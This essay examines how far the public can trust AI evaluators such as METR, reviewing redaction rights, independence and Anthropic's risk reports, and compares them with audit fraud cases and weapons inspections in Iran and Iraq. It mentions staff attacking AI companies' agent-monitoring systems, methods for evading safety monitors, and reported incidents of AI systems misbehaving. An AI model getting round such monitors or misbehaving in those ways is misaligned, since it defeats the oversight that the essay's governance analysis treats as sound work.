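Inspectors must keep their choice of cases secret. KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and former PCAOB employees. Its staff then reviewed some of those audits and improved the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. A state that knew which certificates the treaty institution would recheck could make sure that those few were sound.

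### What an AI verifier's auditors could copy

Repeating the auditors' work has the broadest support, because it was part of the reform in Gujarat and inspection appears to have improved company audits too. It should also be easier with AI. Pollution can change in the ten days between an audit and a recheck, but sealed chip records don't, so a second team can test exactly what the first team tested. Rechecks with the same tools would expose evaluators who invented a result but would repeat any honest mistake.

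Gujarat's 20% recheck rate might be too low for a treaty. At that rate, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked, but one who falsifies a single report has only a 20% chance. Gujarat's auditors told many small lies, whereas a state might need just one false certificate to hide a forbidden run. The institution should therefore recheck the most important data centres every time and pick the others at random.

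Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but very few teams can test an advanced AI verifier. A state could win over all of them in advance. One solution is to draw individual evaluators by lot. Suppose there are 30 qualified evaluators and the inspected state has captured six of them. A team of three would have about a 0.5% chance of consisting entirely of captured evaluators and about a 50% chance of including at least one. A single captured member could leak the team's plans but could not suppress its findings if every member may publish a dissent. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's systems, as they would in a data centre. Members could serve for two years, with some replaced each year so that the team keeps its knowledge.

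The treaty could easily copy central payment by having both governments pay fixed contributions into a fund before anyone knows the results. AI companies could pay a levy into a similar fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, and for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies' money. The evidence from Gujarat and S&P's switch suggests giving that last proposal a high priority. The fee must also cover the full cost of the tests, since auditors who can't afford to take measurements may invent them.

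The team that does the rechecks then becomes the final verifier. In Gujarat, engineering colleges that never audited the plants in the trial did the rechecks, and the two-year trial may have been too short for anyone to corrupt them. For a treaty, experts from the rival government are a better choice, because they have the least reason to collude with evaluators who favour the inspected state. The rival's experts might invent a violation, so the inspected state's experts should be able to run the same test on the same sealed records.

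## Can the public rely on AI evaluators whose evidence is withheld?

No rival government rechecks the work of the evaluators inside AI companies. The companies choose these evaluators and control part of what they publish. On 5 November 2026 one of them, the nonprofit METR, reported that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it used to, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Most people heard only the headline, which was much like the one line of news in the treaty example. AP (2026) reported that, according to an independent monitoring group, Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

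### Publishing conclusions instead of evidence

Brundage and colleagues argued in January that people can't judge from transparency alone how far to trust the companies building the most capable AI. Many details that bear on safety are confidential for good reasons, and interpreting them takes expertise. Outsiders are also right to be sceptical when companies assess themselves, given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They therefore want private auditors to study the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have evaluators publish as much of the evidence as they can.

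People who see only an audit's conclusion need to know how thoroughly the auditors investigated, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, which they describe as best practice at the time, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither of these two levels was technically or organisationally feasible in January.

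So an audit at today's levels requires people to trust the company as well as the auditor. If Anthropic gave its evaluators doctored figures on how its staff use AI, the evaluators might well not notice. METR admitted in 2025 that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer who tried to game a review.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when any assumption stopped being true, perhaps within weeks. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not otherwise influence it. The full report would go to the company's board and in some cases a regulator, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

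The paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects accounting firms. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. However, the nonprofit they propose could also put their employers out of business.

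### METR's record before October

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's safety claims by then. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey was very weak evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

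METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested the model couldn't do this work and nobody had publicly reported the model doing it. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as first received and one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, with an appendix on the differences. This let readers see what had changed after the company responded, which is rare in any kind of auditing.

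According to METR's *Updates*, one staff member spent three weeks in March attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Work like this can help a company fix flaws even if the public never sees the details.

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August, claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this claim on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident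 that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review and to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the minor changes METR made in response to Anthropic's comments did not affect the conclusions. But a veto can mislead the public even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, seven favourable and three unfavourable, and the company quietly blocks two of the unfavourable ones. The public then sees seven favourable reviews out of eight. Even if all eight are honest, people will think better of the company than they should. An evaluator who knows about the veto may also soften a review to get it published.

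### Negotiating the right to publish

The terms were already changing when that review appeared. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

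Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private negotiations both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

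Both precautions would limit what evaluators can learn. An engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator about a safety problem when a colleague is in the room, and an evaluator who has seen only one company can't say whether its practices are unusually bad. Still, the companies' fear is reasonable, because an evaluator that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

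Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six staff received this access, along with company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept a *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove information from them before publication.

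Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and have less freedom to publish. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators. A company is understandably more careful with people it doesn't know. But if evaluators expect more freedom once the company is comfortable with them, they have a reason to be agreeable in their first few reports, when outsiders also know least about them.

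OpenAI announced its own arrangements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four assessors are harder to capture than one, but the agreed scopes could be a bigger restriction than the redactions, because readers can see when a passage is missing but may not think of questions the assessors weren't permitted to ask.

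Anthropic says it keeps some material from the public because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. These reasons call for different treatment, since a method for evading a safety monitor can be published after engineers fix the monitor, whereas a better way to train models may stay valuable for years. Reuters adds that both companies are seeking valuations in the trillions of dollars before possible stock market listings, which gives them another reason to guard commercial secrets and avoid bad publicity. A third person told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

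### The November assessment

This overlap was severe in METR's study of Anthropic's research. METR was investigating how much AI is speeding up the development of AI, and evidence of what makes Anthropic faster could also help its competitors.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the estimate, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

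METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
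|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that growth | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

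METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called this estimate substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

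METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. METR quoted Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

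Disclosing the redactions is good practice, and O'Neill's distinction between secrecy and deception explains why. Readers of the assessment know that something important is missing, roughly what kind of thing it is, and why Anthropic withheld it. They still can't check METR's reasoning, which is a serious loss because METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. When even the people who have seen the evidence disagree or are unsure, other scientists might interpret it differently. A short summary would have been nearly as good as the data if the evidence had all pointed clearly in one direction.

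In the earlier example of open evidence, outsiders caught 15 of the captured auditors' 20 false reports, which cut the chance of a violation from 3.0% to 1.4%. If redactions meant they could catch only 5, a rough estimate of the chance would be 2.5%, so most of the benefit would be lost.

Redactions have not always been this heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. Anthropic also redacted nothing from the October review, although it could have blocked publication entirely. Formal publication rights are therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the public gets. The subject seems to matter more, and the public will probably see the least evidence about how fast AI is improving itself.

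### What METR could reveal anyway

METR's access still produced something that outsiders could not have found themselves. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

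The public wording was technically true, since 1.97 is less than two. But O'Neill's complaint that professionals get an audit and the public gets PR applies here. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

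A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish that comparison, and a company determined to hide embarrassing facts would have used its redaction right to remove it. This is some evidence in favour of both the evaluator and the company, but it is weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic had no obvious interest in denying that it was speeding up. In September, Amodei had named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving quickly.

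Anthropic has a much clearer interest in hearing that its models are safe. METR accepted that the risk was low in May, October and November, while criticising the evidence each time. This is consistent with a low risk that Anthropic documented badly, but also with an evaluator willing to criticise details and reluctant to challenge the main conclusion. Readers can reasonably believe METR that Anthropic has sped up, if they allow a wide margin around the figure of two. They need stronger evidence to believe that the risk is low, and METR has been fairly frank about not having it.

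It is also unclear how much evaluators change what companies do. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report after the May review, so the criticism affected at least that document. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, but this followed a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. A company may find it easier to ignore an evaluator's warning than a widely reported accident.

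### Is METR independent?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. On this view, presenting METR as a comparable check could even help Anthropic avoid real oversight. (Resident bank examiners are a discouraging precedent in any case, since some of them became deferential even though the banks could not dismiss them.)

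Gyges relied partly on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Kwak thought friendships like these were one way regulators come to share an industry's outlook.

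Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has spent heavily on reducing AI risks. Someone who worries about those ties may expect evaluators to exaggerate the danger, while Gyges expects them to be too easy on Anthropic. An evaluator could have both biases, because some of Anthropic's early backers and staff came from the same movement. The evaluator could share their views that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic is handling it more responsibly than its rivals.

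METR has never claimed to be a bank regulator, and in 2024 it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. That statement answers the charge that METR oversold itself, but it supports Gyges's main point. The criticism about authority was also correct in September, and it remained largely correct after the October terms because Anthropic, though it gave up its veto, offered the new access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

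Staffing matters more for some questions than others. A handful of people can compare a public report with a private one, but they can't watch everything that thousands of AI agents do inside a company, and they depend heavily on employees to tell them where to look.

Money is a smaller problem for METR than for most auditors. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, and Anthropic paid it nothing for the November assessment. But METR discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Anthropic itself says evaluators should not depend on a company financially or operationally. METR could probably afford to buy its own tokens now, which would be an easy improvement. But it cannot buy access to unpublished data, so a company that wanted to pressure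 METR would be more likely to threaten to withhold that access.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Shared rules make it harder for a company to find an evaluator who will accept worse terms. But the standard has the weakness of self-regulation, as did the old American system in which accounting firms reviewed one another. The body that Brundage and colleagues propose would have more authority, because it could remove an evaluator's accreditation.

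### Governments as evaluators and readers

Government evaluation could solve part of the problem, because a company can't choose its government the way it can choose another evaluator. The American experience so far is not encouraging. The White House has a voluntary framework for testing AI models. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group that the administration would not produce key documents.

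A public body is not necessarily open about its evaluations. METR's readers know what kinds of evidence they are missing, but the public lacks key documents on how the government's scheme is supposed to work. A government may also be lenient because it wants its national AI industry to succeed, much as American state bank supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

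Governments also draw on the same small group of experts. METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. This improves the governments' work, but if METR's methods miss a risk, a government evaluation that uses them may miss it too. Agreement between METR and a government would then be weaker evidence than it looks.

A legislature could also help by reading what the public can't. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. Anthropic declined on 4 December, explaining that publishing the redacted material could accelerate other AI developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the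 public, but pointed out that this was no reason to refuse a committee a confidential copy. He asked for one by 11 December.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding evidence is what competitors would learn, and a committee of MPs is not a competitor. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could let a few members and a technical adviser read the report in a closed room without taking copies. Brundage and colleagues already recommend giving full reports to regulators in some cases. MPs would need expert help to understand the evidence, and citizens would then have to trust the MPs. But voters, unlike Anthropic, can remove MPs, and the MPs could say whether the redactions hid anything that would change a reader's assessment.

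### Scoring the arrangement

Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets none of the five conditions fully.

| Condition | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Partly met | METR discloses the gaps, but outsiders can't see most of the key evidence |
| Independent audit | Partly met | Anthropic pays METR no fee, but chose it and controls its access |
| Adversarial plurality | Barely met | There are several evaluators, but none clearly gains by exposing another |
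| Liability | Barely met | METR mainly risks its reputation and its grants |
| Exit | Barely met | Anthropic can leave METR more easily than the public can |

The score for independence would rise if someone other than Anthropic assigned the evaluators. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose could assign them and pay them from a central fund like Gujarat's. Even if there were too few qualified teams for a lottery, the body could at least appoint a second team that Anthropic had not chosen.

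That team would help with plurality only if it had METR's access and answered the same question. At present Anthropic's evaluators have different specialities, so SecureBio is unlikely to catch a mistake in METR's estimate of research speed. METR is also on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists, which lets it compare the companies but means its errors could affect the public's view of both. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, and each would like to see the other's safety claims fail, but neither will let the other's staff into its offices. As a partial substitute, each company could nominate an independent team to examine the other, under a contract that bars the team from sharing secrets with the company that nominated it.

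On liability, METR has a lot to lose, because it lives on donations and would probably lose most of its funding if it were caught knowingly covering up a danger. In the earlier condition for honesty, *V* is therefore large for METR even if *P* is close to zero. But this does little to prevent honest mistakes or unconscious bias, and the chance of discovery falls when nobody else can see the evidence. Redactions therefore weaken METR's incentive to be honest as well as the public's ability to check its work.

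Of the conditions for reasonable trust, this arrangement comes closest to reversing exit, the ability to turn to someone else. People who doubt METR's reports have no other outside view of Anthropic's internal data on research speed, while Anthropic could in principle end METR's access and invite a friendlier evaluator. Building up a second evaluator would take years. In the meantime, AI companies could promise to announce within a week whenever they end or reduce an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator publish its own account of the reasons. This would not prevent a company from dismissing an evaluator over an unwelcome finding, but it would make the dismissal public.

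## Can states trust the inspectors they admit?

AI companies worry that evaluators will leave with company secrets. Governments that admit weapons inspectors have had the same worry for decades, with more at stake, because a description of a bunker can help an enemy bomb it. The governments that rely on the inspections worry that the inspectors will miss cheating or choose to overlook it. It is hard to ease one worry without making the other worse, because inspectors who can look anywhere miss less but learn more secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and see it as the central political problem for some AI agreements.

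### Inspectors from the other side

One answer is for each side to send its own inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah, at a plant where Hercules had made rocket motors for a banned American missile.

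The Votkinsk factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike from outside, so American inspectors were allowed to measure large vehicles, X-ray part of each missile and look inside a few canisters a year. In March 1990 the Soviets sent several missiles out without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two governments disagreed about how to operate the machine. They settled the dispute by negotiation, and it probably helped that each had inspectors living on the other's territory and could retaliate in kind.

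This arrangement, called *party-on-party* inspection, deals with bias by not requiring anyone to be neutral. The American government relied on inspectors it had chosen itself, who would have betrayed their country by ignoring an SS-20. The Soviet government knew which country any spies among them would be working for, and could confine the inspectors to the factory gate. But the arrangement gave everyone else much less assurance. A Norwegian who wanted to know whether both sides were complying had to take the word of two governments with a stake in the answer.

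Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, counted how often the parties to a treaty verify each other's compliance. They took 99 verification mechanisms, spread across just over 30 agreements, from an Uppsala University database that covers 1959 to 2015. In bilateral agreements, 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95%) relied on the parties themselves. In agreements with more members, 53% did, while 26% used a body that the treaty had created and 21% used an existing outside body.

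If every member of a treaty inspects every other, the number of inspection arrangements rises quickly with membership. Two states need two, ten need 90, and the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 37,056. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

Such bodies matter most when one state accuses another. They account for only 21% of the 99 mechanisms, but for 9 of the 13 that provide for *challenge inspections*, which follow a suspicion of cheating. These figures count treaty provisions, not visits. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a challenge inspection of another, but none ever has. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such rights when a great power backs the suspected violator. The counts also can't show which kind of inspector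 works better, because many of the bilateral mechanisms come from a few treaties between the same two rivals.

### The right to refuse an inspector

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to build weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites. States let its staff in partly because each state has a say in who comes.

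*The Agency's Inspectorate* (IAEA, 1961) set out the procedure for proposing inspectors to a state. The director general tells the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. It can object then or at any later time, and the director general must propose someone else. If a state keeps refusing, and the director general thinks this would impede inspections, the case may go to the Board of Governors, which now consists of 35 governments. The IAEA's later model agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept this design. Under it, the Board considers the matter "with a view to appropriate action", which leaves the Board free to do nothing.

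A government may have good reason to refuse an inspector it suspects of working for an enemy's intelligence service. But it can also use the right of refusal to remove the inspectors most likely to catch it breaking the rules. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who were experts on uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, protested in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. He conceded that the rules formally permitted the move, but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented.

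Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry said it excluded the inspectors in retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain. That complaint is about four governments and gives no reason to doubt the inspectors. Yet Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate* reports that the IAEA's Board took no action at its meeting that November.

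The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. States can object to inspectors in advance, but once a state is notified of an inspection, it can't remove anyone from the team. An AI treaty could also limit the number of objections. Suppose it has 30 qualified evaluators, and each state may strike three names a year without giving reasons. If only six of the 30 know how to find runs in the eighth disguise, a cheating state would strike three of them. The limit should therefore apply within each speciality, and a state that wants to exceed it should have to convince a panel.

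### Iran after the bombing

Relations between Iran and the agency became much worse in 2025. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025) reports that on 9 June Grossi accused Iran of having secretly obtained and studied confidential IAEA documents some years earlier, which suggests that hosts can spy on inspectors too. On 12 June the Board found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in.

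The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Shafaq News' *Iran bars IAEA chief over alleged leaks to Israel* (2025) then reported that an adviser to the speaker of Iran's parliament had accused Grossi of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists. A week later, Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025) reported an MP's allegation that inspectors had hidden microchips in their shoes. Outsiders have had no way to check either claim.

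A smaller dispute is better documented. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) admits that after visiting the enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May, inspectors took back to Vienna some pages describing its interior that should have stayed at the site. The agency returned the pages on 26 May and expressed regret. In August, Iran objected to the two inspectors involved. The agency called the objection unjustified, saying the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. By then the United States had bombed Fordow, and a government in Iran's position would be unlikely to accept the agency's judgement of what is harmless, even if that judgement was right.

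Inspections have barely resumed. Iran cancelled an agreement on restarting them after the Board passed another critical resolution in November 2025, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025). The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), as of this November Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. It also worries about leaks, because the United States has offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

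At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to state-run Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran may well fear another attack and also be glad to keep inspectors away.

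Whatever the motive, the IAEA has lost what it calls *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where the material is. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which Grossi has said could be enough for ten bombs. The IAEA is supposed to check such material every month but hasn't seen it since June 2025. An AI treaty would be at least as vulnerable to a gap like this. If a forbidden training run takes four months, a state that excluded inspectors for 17 months could complete four. Chips that keep making sealed records while inspectors are shut out would help, provided the inspectors eventually get back in and the state hasn't destroyed the chips.

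### Inspectors on loan

Iran's fear that inspectors serve its enemies had a precedent in neighboring Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its inspectors could go anywhere at any time. UNSCOM had to start quickly, so it borrowed staff. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a later account by UN inspectors, records that national governments lent and paid almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspection teams.

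UNSCOM's inspectors were good at their work. They supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons and gathered enough evidence to force Iraq to admit to a biological weapons programme. Together with the IAEA, they uncovered programmes well beyond what outside intelligence agencies had suspected, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. But Iraq was also hiding things, and UNSCOM began to study its methods of concealment.

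*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reported that UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, working for UNSCOM, eavesdropped on Saddam Hussein's closest security forces in 1996 and 1997. They carried commercial equipment that recorded the forces' coded radio messages. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States, which had the experts to interpret them. In 1998 an American device replaced this equipment. It sent its data by satellite to the US National Security Agency, which passed some of it back to UNSCOM, according to The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*.

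An inspector could learn from the messages how Iraq moved weapons out of sight, and a military planner could learn how its president's guards worked. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials called the intelligence a by-product of the inspections. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's head, denied that his staff were spies. In March 1999 the Washington Post made the more serious allegation that American agents had posed as UN inspectors for three years and spied on Iraq's military without UNSCOM's knowledge (CBS News, *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*). The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but refused to comment on whether UNSCOM knew.

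In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was obstructing inspections and withdrew the inspectors for their safety, just before the United States and Britain began bombing. The next month, American newspapers reported that information from UNSCOM's work had helped the United States choose targets, according to the Arms Control Association. Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return, and in December 1999 a divided Security Council replaced it with a new body, UNMOVIC.

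Iraq had long said that the inspectors were collecting intelligence for hostile purposes. Its complaints were easy to dismiss as another excuse because it had lied to the inspectors for years about its weapons, but they were partly right. Iraq would have had reason to discredit even honest inspectors, so its motives and record were not enough to judge whether the accusation was true.

### What UNMOVIC changed

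A UN panel recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, and the Security Council largely followed its advice. The Arms Control Association notes that one aim was to stop governments from planting intelligence agents in the teams.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | On loan from governments | UN employees on long contracts |
| Inspectors | On loan for each mission | UN employees on short contracts, from a standing list |
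| Inspection and analysis | The same small staff did both | Separate divisions, with some rotation |

These changes made the inspectors more independent of individual governments, but the new body, UNMOVIC, was less independent of the Security Council as a whole. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that the Council had focused on supervising UNMOVIC's chairman instead of controlling Iraq.

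UNMOVIC began inspecting Iraq in November 2002. By then American intelligence agencies had told their government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In less than four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found missiles that flew further than the UN allowed and supervised the destruction of dozens of them. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed making chemical or biological weapons, and the IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, said later that his teams had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence agencies suggested, and never a weapon of mass destruction.

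The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the CIA oversaw, then searched the country with far more freedom than the inspectors had. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no stockpiles left. The inspectors had therefore been closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies both after 1991, when they found more than the agencies expected, and in 2003, when they found less.

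UNMOVIC had not proved Iraq innocent. It could not account for some old stocks, partly because Iraq had destroyed weapons and records in secret, and Blix never reported that Iraq had disarmed. Suppose a government began 90% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons and gave the inspectors a 50% chance of finding them. After a fruitless search, it should still have been about 82% sure. Had it given them a 90% chance, it should have been only about 47% sure. A clean report persuades only governments that already think the inspectors are good at finding weapons, and UNSCOM's discoveries were a reason to think so.

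Agreement among intelligence agencies also misled people. American and British assessments both drew on an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who later admitted inventing his story about mobile biological laboratories. A second auditor is likewise worth much less than it seems if it can fail for the same reason as the first.

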